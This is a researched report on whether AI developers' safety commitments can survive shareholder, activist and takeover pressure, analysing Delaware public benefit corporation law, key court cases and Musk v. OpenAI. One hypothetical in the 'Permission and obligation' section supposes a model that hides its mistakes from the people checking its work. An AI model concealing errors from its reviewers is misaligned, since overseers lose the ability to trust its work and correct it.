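# Can safety-committed AI companies withstand shareholder and activist pressure?

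## How investors press a company, and what can protect its mission

A safety commitment is a company's promise to delay, restrict, test or forgo something for the sake of safety, even at a commercial cost. Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made such promises, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies also depend on investors who expect a return. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 19, 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, so it now faces the pressures of a public listing.

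Both companies have adopted legal structures that are supposed to let directors keep such promises when investors object. Judging whether these structures would work requires knowing who decides what in a company under ordinary corporate law, and how outsiders can get a decision changed.

### Who decides what

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which oversees strategy and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and other senior managers. Shareholders themselves have no right to manage day-to-day operations, according to Open Casebook, a law textbook. A shareholder who dislikes a decision to hold back a product therefore cannot overrule it, but can sell their stock, sue, or help vote in different directors.

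The vote is the strongest of these. Delaware's rules matter most in the United States because Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Shareholders can also put proposals on the ballot, but these seldom pass. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026) counted 146 environmental and social proposals that came to a vote in 2026, with AI a fast-growing topic among them. None passed, and average support was around 10%, so the ballot proposal is a weak tool for shareholders who want a developer to be more careful.

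Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for them with loyalty and care. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, explains that these duties guide directors because shareholders put their capital at risk and entrust it to them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* says loyalty means that directors act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for themselves. Loyalty also rules out breaking the law to make a profit. Care means looking critically at the important information before deciding, and Delaware's courts find a breach only when directors have fallen drastically short.

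The same courts apply the business judgment rule, which means they don't second-guess directors who are informed, free of conflicts and acting in good faith. Suppose the board of an ordinary software company reads worrying test results and postpones a launch by two months. If most of the directors have nothing personal to gain from the delay, a judge will not ask whether it was wise, even if it turns out badly. If most of them have a conflict, the rule may not protect them, and they may have to prove that the decision was fair. The rule also doesn't apply to elections, so shareholders who opposed the delay can still vote the directors out.

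### Activists, proxy contests and hostile bids

An activist investor buys shares in a company to change its strategy, board or ownership. It is usually a hedge fund with a small percentage of the shares. It starts by writing privately to the board. If the directors refuse its demands, it may publish its letters, put up a campaign website, brief journalists and threaten a shareholder vote.

Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted 184 new campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, the busiest six months on record. Activists wanted a merger, sale or similar deal in 40% of them, a different use of the company's cash in 39%, and new directors in 35%. At technology companies, 46% of campaigns concerned strategy, and many of those were about the company's approach to AI. The hedge fund Elliott was the busiest activist of 2025. It launched 18 campaigns that year and put nearly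 $20 billion into them, according to The Star's *Activist investors set new campaigns record* (2026). It pressed the clothing company Lululemon to consider a particular candidate for chief executive and the mining company Barrick to consider breaking up.

If the company and an activist cannot agree, they may end up in a proxy contest, a fight for shareholders' votes, usually over who sits on the board. Most shareholders never attend the annual meeting and instead vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes. The activist nominates its own candidates, and both sides seek the support of the few large shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) describes shareholder bases as increasingly passive and concentrated, and singles out three index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

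Activist campaigns rarely reach a shareholder vote. Saffari found that only six of the 98 campaigns that ended in 2026 did, and that activists won 57 of their 58 new board seats by settlement. This is partly because of the universal proxy card, a single ballot that lists both sides' candidates. It has made it easier for activists to win one seat but almost impossible to win a majority of the board, so a company has good reason to offer a seat or two and avoid a contested vote.

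Chief executives often leave as well, and 49 did so within a year of an activist targeting their company. That figure overstates the activists' influence, since they pick companies that are doing badly, and boards of such companies tend to replace the chief executive anyway. The settlements are a better guide to how pressure would affect a safety commitment, because directors could agree to drop it in a private negotiation without a shareholder vote.

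A hostile bid is an attempt to buy a company without its board's agreement. The bidder offers more than the market price and either takes the offer directly to the shareholders or asks them to elect directors who will accept it. A high enough price can make the bid hard for directors to refuse. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong man to police public debate, they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

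### The protections

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. People often confuse this legal status with B Corp certification, which B Lab, a private nonprofit, awards to businesses that meet its standards. A Delaware PBC does not need the certification. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains that a company gains the legal status by amending its founding documents and does not have to meet a performance standard, while certified companies must meet B Lab's standards and reapply every three years. In 2026, B Lab replaced its minimum score with minimum requirements in seven areas, according to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification new standards and practical implications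 for companies*.

Multi-class shares carry unequal votes, which lets a small group control a company it mostly does not own. Anthropic describes such a structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling stock to the public. An ordinary Class A share carries one vote, while a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, an entity owned by the seven co-founders.

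On a staggered board, only some directors come up for election each year. Delaware law lets a company divide its directors into up to three groups, so an investor seeking a majority may have to win at two annual meetings. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors only for cause, which in practice means serious misconduct.

A poison pill lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares at a discount once that buyer's stake passes a set level. The new shares dilute the buyer's holding and make the takeover far more expensive. A board can usually adopt one without a shareholder vote.

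A mission guardian is a foundation, trust or independent board that has legal powers over a company and is supposed to use them to protect the company's purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board of the for-profit company and owns part of it.

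Unequal votes, staggered boards and poison pills keep outsiders from taking control, whether the founder wants to keep a safety commitment or drop it. Only PBC status and a mission guardian concern the company's purpose. Protections can also put investors off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might discount Anthropic's stock because it is a PBC. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a depressed share price attracts activists and bidders.

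### What makes a safety commitment costly

Much safety work costs a developer little or helps it sell its products. Business customers want models that behave predictably, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand. Investors have no reason to oppose such work. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Four kinds of commitment can become costly.

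The first is delaying a model. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter's close reading of the filing, still considered the quarter weak, after a period when Anthropic's models had compared poorly with rivals'. Waiting a few months for safety tests could also make a product less competitive and slow growth. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow development on its own.

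Refusing a use or a customer is the safety commitment with the best-documented cost. Anthropic rejected a condition that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that other customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute, however the litigation ends.

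Developers can also spend computing power on safety work, since testing for dangerous behaviour uses the same supply of chips as training models and serving customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and noted that the company admitted it had underestimated its needs in the past. When capacity is short, the company cannot sell the computing time that researchers use to test a model. This use of computing power is harder for outsiders to see than a delay or a lost contract, and managers can cut it without announcing anything.

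The last kind is withholding a product from general sale. If a model excels at finding software flaws, a developer might offer it only to vetted security teams, because criminals could use it to break into systems. The developer has already paid to train the model, so most of the revenue it turns away would have been profit. Morningstar advised investors to watch for delays and for the possibility that stronger safeguards might limit how much Anthropic can earn from its most capable models.

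### Six routes of pressure

People who want a developer to drop a costly commitment can try to get their way by six routes.

1. Lawsuits: a shareholder asks a court to penalise the directors or undo their decision.
2. Shareholder votes: an activist campaigns for a different strategy or different directors, and settles or goes to a ballot.
3. Takeover bids: a buyer offers shareholders a price high enough that they, or the board, give way.
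4. Control of board seats: whoever has the right to choose the directors picks people who do not share the commitment.
5. Pressure that needs no vote: staff threaten to leave, funders hold back money, suppliers hold back computing power, or a government cancels contracts.
6. The company's own change of mind: its leaders rewrite the commitment, perhaps because a competitor has caught up.

A protection against one kind of pressure may not work against another. A poison pill can stop a hostile buyer, but it is useless against engineers who threaten to resign. The founders' 50.1% at Anthropic makes an activist's campaign for the ordinary board seats close to hopeless, but it doesn't prevent the founders from reconsidering.

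### Permission and obligation

A company's structure may permit directors to put the mission first without being punished, or it may oblige them to, meaning that someone can make them do so. Companies' public statements tend to blur this distinction, and some pledges create no obligation at all. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but Ortutay pointed out that the words were not legally binding.

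Suppose a public benefit corporation (PBC) is ready to release a new model, but its safety team has found that the model sometimes hides mistakes from the people checking its work. The team asks for three more months of tests, and the directors read its report, discuss it and agree to wait. Shareholders who sued over the delay would be unlikely to win, because the directors weighed the public benefit against profit, as the law requires.

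Suppose the same directors read the same report and release the model in March. They reason that customers will benefit, that a less careful rival would otherwise take the market, and that the revenue will pay for later safety research. This also balances the interests, and a court would very probably leave the decision alone. The directors were free to delay or release the model. They would have been obliged to wait only if someone else, such as a trust with the power to replace them, could have made them do so.

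## Step 1: What the law lets directors do and what it makes them do

The outcome of a lawsuit over a safety commitment would depend on what the directors owed and to whom. For ordinary companies, judges have mostly decided this, and three cases cover most of the relevant law. Delaware also has a short statute for public benefit corporations (PBCs), which changes some of the rules.

### Ordinary companies

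In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and the Dodge brothers owned 10%. The company had just made about $60 million in a year and held more than $50 million in cash. Ford nevertheless announced that the company would pay no more special dividends, which had totaled $41 million since 1911. He planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. He also planned to spend the profits on doubling the factory and building an iron smelter. He told the press that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodges sued for a dividend and an order stopping the expansion.

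In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court gave the Dodge brothers only the dividend. It wrote that a company of this kind exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not replace it with another. The company had to pay out half of its accumulated cash surplus, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted in *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927). But the Michigan judges refused to stop the factory or the smelter. They wrote that they were "not business experts" and that a company must often plan for a distant future. Ford could also raise his prices again at any time.

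Lawyers still argue about how much the famous sentence matters. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, and the court did say that the company owed a large dividend even if one accepted the whole expansion plan, because it had more cash than the plan needed. Roe (2021) finds business reasons behind Ford's decisions, including a highly profitable monopoly and a need for cash to build the River Rouge factory. Ford might have done better in court if he had emphasized the factory over the benefits to mankind.

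A Michigan ruling doesn't bind Delaware's judges, who faced a similar question over the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Craigslist charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares and didn't want to earn more. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company in a $32 million deal, which paid the two men $8 million each. When eBay launched a competing site three years later, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a poison pill, issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and staggered the board so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat.

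Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture from a buyer who might take over after their deaths. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that defence in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark, et al* (2010). The judge admired their wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The Inc. after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand.

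The ruling was narrower than that line suggests. The judge did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he noted that the two men could keep its culture as long as they held a majority. They lost over a takeover defence. Delaware's courts test such defences more strictly than other decisions, requiring directors to show that they reasonably saw a threat and responded in proportion. Everyday decisions fall under the business judgment rule. The judge explained that under this rule the court won't question a rational view that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders.

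That is why a director who can name a long-run business reason for caution is usually safe. The directors of an ordinary AI developer might hold back a risky model because an accident would drive away customers, bring lawsuits and lead to harsher regulation. They don't have to prove any of this, as long as their view is rational and honestly held. A director who announces that shareholders will end up poorer, and that this is acceptable, loses this protection.

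James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to use the same duties to make directors more careful. Most of Meta's public shares belong to large institutions that are invested across the whole economy. McRitchie argued that Meta hurt these shareholders when it made money in ways that damaged everyone else. He cited press reports that Meta's internal research had found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta had allegedly done nothing about this because its revenue depended on young users.

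In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The judge held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, a principle he considered so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to state it. He compared the alleged harms to pollution. A factory's owners can profit from a dirty process while their neighbours are harmed, and regulation or taxes can address that harm. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can say so in its charter, the founding document it files with the state.

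CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that Delaware law lets directors consider harm to outsiders but doesn't compel them to, though it criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on whether they may. If an ordinary developer releases a model that helps criminals rob strangers, its directors must obey the law, but they need to count the strangers' losses only so far as those losses affect the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Beyond that, they have considerable freedom to be careful but very little obligation.

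### The public benefit statute, clause by clause

Delaware created its version of the PBC in 2013. The rules take up eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, and three matter most for directors.

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) notes that the older benefit corporation, a related form available in other states, has the broader purpose of "creating a general public benefit". Delaware lets each company define its own benefit and sets no minimum size or cost. A developer that promises to benefit humanity leaves its directors far more discretion than one that promises to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.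 *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to be precise, because directors can only balance interests that they have identified.

Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated benefit. But it doesn't rank or weight these interests, and nothing in it stops a board from heavily favoring profit.

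**Section 365(b)** provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because the public benefit is meant to help them or the company affects them. If a careless release shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital may have a claim against the company under some other law, but it can't sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Only shareholders who hold enough stock can enforce the balancing requirement.

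Under the clause, the law also treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute.

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, showed how hard that protection is to overcome. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to breach the terms of its loans because it was short of cash. A committee of three directors accepted a rescue from two lenders, who could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The conversion would raise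 the lenders' stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee for not looking hard enough for a better deal.

The court dismissed the case in July 2026. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee had no conflicts. Their complaint about the search concerned only shareholders' money, and the judge held that they also had to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. He read the test of ordinary, sound judgment as a ban on waste, which directors violate only if the company gets nothing at all for what it gives, and MPower had received money it badly needed. The court also held that PBC directors need not pursue only the highest price when control changes hands, which matters for takeover bids.

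The result is weaker evidence of good conduct than it may seem. Cooley pointed out that the board's records had not shown any balancing, and that the board won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance. The judge also left open whether "informed" sets a stricter standard for a deal that transfers control than for an everyday decision.

Under section 365(c), even a board's complete failure to consider the public benefit does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of two other sections of Delaware's company law, provided its members have no conflict of interest and the charter does not provide otherwise. Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 governs when the company may cover directors' legal costs and losses. If the charter includes the usual protection, directors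 who failed to consider the public benefit would therefore be unlikely to pay damages personally. A court could still block or undo their decision if the plaintiffs got past section 365(b).

Amendments in 2020 made this protection from liability the default. Before then, a company had to write it into its charter. Now a company has it unless the charter gives it up, so a founder who wants directors to face personal liability for ignoring the mission must put that in the charter. The duty to balance did not change, and the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) has it in identical words.

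Under the 2020 amendments, owning the company's stock also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against other interests, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company. Directors of AI developers may hold very valuable shares, so without this provision a plaintiff could have argued that every decision they made in favour of profit was self-interested.

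**Section 366** requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did, so the board judges the company by standards it chose itself. The charter or bylaws can require the company to publish the statement, use an outside standard or get a third party's certification. Without such a clause, the company can share the statement only with its shareholders. The section contains no penalty for a poor statement.

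### One finished model, two decisions

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at breaking into the software banks use. Selling it now would bring in $500 million over the next four months. The safety team wants to hold it back for those four months so that the banks can repair their systems.

At an ordinary company, the directors could agree and record that a wave of thefts would bring lawsuits and frighten away business customers. A shareholder who sued over the lost $500 million would almost certainly lose under the business judgment rule. But suppose one director insists that the minutes record her real view, that the company would earn more by selling now, even in the long run, and that protecting strangers' savings is worth the loss. If the rest of the board agrees with her, a plaintiff can quote her statement alongside the Craigslist ruling.

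At a PBC the same sentence would help the directors. Bank customers are among the people the release would materially affect, and the statute requires directors to weigh their interests. The board would still need to look at the revenue estimate, because it must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. PBC status lets directors give their real reason for caution and stay cautious when there is no longer a business case for it. This matters much more when a developer decides never to sell a profitable model than when a delay costs little and is easy to justify commercially.

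Now suppose the directors release the model at once. At an ordinary company, securing $500 million is a rational purpose, and after the Meta case the directors owe nothing to bank customers as such. The release would be hard to challenge unless it broke the law or the directors had a conflict of interest.

PBC directors have to do more work, but they can reach the same decision. They read the safety team's report, ask how many banks have fixed the flaws, and conclude that the revenue and the model's value to security teams outweigh the risk of thefts. The decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, and plenty of sensible people might approve it. Section 365(b) would very probably protect these directors, as it would have if they had waited.

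The directors would be in more trouble if they had never asked for the safety report, or if most of them had a private stake in a business that planned to resell the model. In either case, a plaintiff could challenge how they made the decision. If they were careless but had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) would still limit what they paid. Directors who ignore safety findings put themselves in a worse legal position, so a safety team at a PBC has good reason to get its findings into the board's papers, though it can't count on the law to make the board agree.

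### How public benefit corporations behave

The best data on PBCs concern their funding. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) covers every Delaware PBC that received investment between 2013 and 2019. These 295 companies, including the shoe maker Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade, had raised more than $2.5 billion in total. Their backers included traditional venture capital firms, which owe their own investors a return. The PBCs' funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of ordinary start-ups.

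PBCs that sold to consumers raised more on average than other PBCs. This fits the suspicion that some companies use the label as marketing, which critics call purpose-washing, although the researchers considered other explanations. They concluded that PBC status was probably secondary for investors, who tolerated a wider purpose as long as they also saw a profit motive.

These findings make it hard to argue that PBC status deters investors. But investors may have been relaxed partly because they didn't expect the status to cost them much. Dorff and colleagues measured who invested, so their data can't show whether any board later gave up profit for its mission. Their companies were also mostly young and small, while a listed AI developer earns billions of dollars a quarter. Larger test cases are only now appearing. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, another law firm's briefing,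 counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

There is less evidence about the required reports, and it is less favorable. One of the critical accounts that Dorff and colleagues cite, a 2018 article in the magazine *Oregon Business*, described confusion and lax reporting among benefit companies, Oregon's version of the PBC. Delaware's rules differ, so the article doesn't show how companies there behave. Delaware's rules may even make bad reporting harder to detect, since a PBC there can lawfully keep its statement from the public.

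### Does the duty to balance have any force?

Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many corporate boards, wrote after the MPower ruling that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. This is a correct reading of section 365(a). *A Strong First Step* (2026), an essay on Michael Dorff's book about PBCs, predicts that the duty will change decisions, because boards that take it seriously will consider all the costs and benefits, not just the effect on profit.

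That argument depends on boards that already take the duty seriously, but a more modest version doesn't. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to take reasonable steps to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to record this in their minutes, and directors who want legal protection have good reason to follow that advice. So even a board with little enthusiasm for the mission may ask for a safety assessment before a launch and spend part of a meeting on it. This could occasionally change a close decision, though a board set on releasing a model could have the same discussion and release it anyway.

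Fisch and Davidoff Solomon are more doubtful about the statute's value now that shareholders can abandon PBC status more easily. Other critics argue that directors didn't need the PBC form even for permission, because ordinary company law already gave them enough latitude. Cooley notes that many states also have laws that let directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and communities, usually without requiring them to.

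The Craigslist case is a good reason to think the permission is worth having. If Newmark and Buckmaster had run a PBC whose charter named free classified advertising as its public benefit, they could have defended that aim openly, although they would still have had to justify the poison pill. The doubters are more convincing on obligation, because almost any informed, unconflicted decision satisfies the duty that the statute gives directors.

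The MPower ruling came from a trial court and rested on a thin complaint, so it doesn't entirely settle the question. A court would face a harder case if a plaintiff obtained a board's minutes and found that the directors had never discussed the public benefit. That plaintiff would have to be a shareholder willing to pay for a lawsuit that might reduce the value of their own stock.

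## Step 2: Who can sue, and what the lawsuits have achieved

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of its outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

### The ownership threshold

For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold applies, because 2% of the company would be worth more. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so plaintiffs would need about 24,100 shares at that price. They can pool their holdings. The law values the shares on the day they sue, so they would need 40,000 shares at $50 each, or 20,000 at $100.

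The threshold is far higher at a large company that has not listed its shares. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost roughly $17 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, so he could probably have met the threshold alone, but hardly any outside critic could. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

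Small shareholders once had some basis for arguing that the threshold did not apply to them, because the old wording, preserved in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company keeps any money recovered. Since the 2020 amendments, section 367 has also covered individual suits and every other type.

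Many investors could afford 24,100 Anthropic shares, but owning them isn't enough to win a lawsuit. In a derivative suit, they must also have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so a campaigner can't read about a reckless release and then buy shares to challenge it. They must normally ask the board to sue first, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly. Even then, section 365(b) protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

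The plaintiffs would also have little to gain. Suppose a pension fund with $2 million of stock persuades a judge to stop a launch that would have earned the company $500 million. The fund pays its lawyers, receives no damages, and owns shares that are probably worth less. A fund that thinks the directors are too cautious has a better financial reason to sue, and it can use the same section, because shareholders' financial interests are among those the directors must balance.

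### The record so far

Delaware's courts took 13 years to rule on the duties of a PBC's directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no case law had directly addressed PBCs before the July 2026 ruling on MPower, the student lender that accepted a rescue from two of its creditors.

The 11 MPower plaintiffs, including the Educational Testing Service, owned nearly 30% of the common stock and wanted a better deal for shareholders. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had written to the board to object to the rescue and ask for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. The complaint did not allege that the directors had neglected the students MPower was supposed to help.

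The plaintiffs raised the balancing duty only after the directors had invoked section 365(b). They argued in a brief that the committee had never balanced anything and so did not deserve the protection. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this argument because the plaintiffs hadn't included the allegation in their complaint. The judge pointed out that they could have demanded the company's books and records before suing. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claims again.

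The plaintiffs had also sued the two lenders for helping the directors breach their duties. That claim failed because the plaintiffs had not shown a breach. An investor who presses a PBC's board to drop a safety commitment would have the same defense if section 365(b) protected the board's decision.

As of July 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a suit by shareholders who wanted a PBC to do more for its mission. There are many benefit corporations that shareholders could sue. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 in 13 jurisdictions with usable public records. That count excludes Delaware and includes many inactive companies. Colorado, for example, lists more than 3,000, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026.

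Some other states allow more people to sue. Under section 14623 of the California Corporations Code, any director of a benefit corporation, or any shareholder regardless of stake, can bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, and so can anyone the company has named in its articles or bylaws. A developer incorporated as a benefit corporation in California could therefore give an independent safety organization the right to sue it. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so this law does not apply to them.

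California does not allow damages for a company's failure to create a public benefit. Massachusetts has a similar limit, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* makes such a proceeding the only way to enforce the duties. State trial courts publish few decisions, so the lack of a well-known case does not prove that nobody has sued.

In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, the law professor Brett McDonnell (2025) thinks that such suits will probably fail and that this weakens the main reason for having the legal form. A founder willing to give up some profit needs to convince investors, employees and customers of this, and becoming a benefit corporation should give them a promise they can enforce. But if a lawsuit has almost no chance of succeeding, a founder who cares only about profit can make the same promise with little risk, and outsiders can't tell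 the two founders apart.

McDonnell favors stronger enforcement even if it deters some founders and investors, because he thinks most of them would not have meant the promise. Michael Dorff, whose book he was reviewing, would rather wait until more companies have adopted the form. McDonnell also doubts that lawmakers can ever define the right balance precisely. He would give employees and other affected groups a say in how companies strike it.

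The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies in early 2026 show how much discretion the duty leaves. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI signed an agreement with an additional restriction of its own. Both were PBCs selling nearly identical services. The Grunin Center concluded that the legal form did not constrain the companies in this case, and OpenAI could plausibly defend its decision as serving its mission.

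Even untested, this duty gives a cautious board a reason to listen to its safety team. But no court is known to have stopped a release under it, so it would be a mistake to count on one to do so.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to hold an AI developer to its mission relied on charity law. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, accusing Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, for helping them.

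Musk began with 26 claims. By April 2026, four remained for trial against OpenAI and its leaders, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). These were breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose), unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit), fraud, and constructive fraud, which does not require an intent to deceive. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed three claims that Musk brought on behalf of the nonprofit, because he had no legal standing to represent it.

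In March 2025 she also refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. The company finished converting its for-profit arm into a PBC that October, so Musk had to ask the court to undo a completed deal. Shortly before the trial, he changed his demands so that any money would go to the charity rather than to him. He wanted Altman removed from the nonprofit's board, Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs at the for-profit company, and their equity given to the charity. OpenAI objected that he could not change remedies so late.

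The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company without Musk. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused. Their lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

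The case instead depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if it had arisen before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits.

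Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice left this dispute for the jury. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and to bring his claim against Microsoft. The verdict was only advisory, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims. When the verdict arrived, she was already hearing a witness who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

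Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome "substantive". The verdict did settle when Musk's claims arose, but neither side can cite it as a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had misused charitable assets.

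Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Appeals judges rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. Even if Musk won on timing, he would still need a court to rule in his favor on the charitable trust.

The deadline for suing is a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages over about six years. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is obvious.

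### Attorneys general and campaigners

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help may be the whole public. Few of them have enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit, and if they could all sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers. State law therefore gives the attorney general the main responsibility for suing on the public's behalf. An attorney general can investigate a charity and ask a court to protect its assets, and doesn't need to be a donor to do so.

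That power covers OpenAI because a nonprofit still sits above the for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used it to negotiate conditions before the restructuring went ahead. Anthropic started as a for-profit company, so it has no comparable charitable assets for them to protect.

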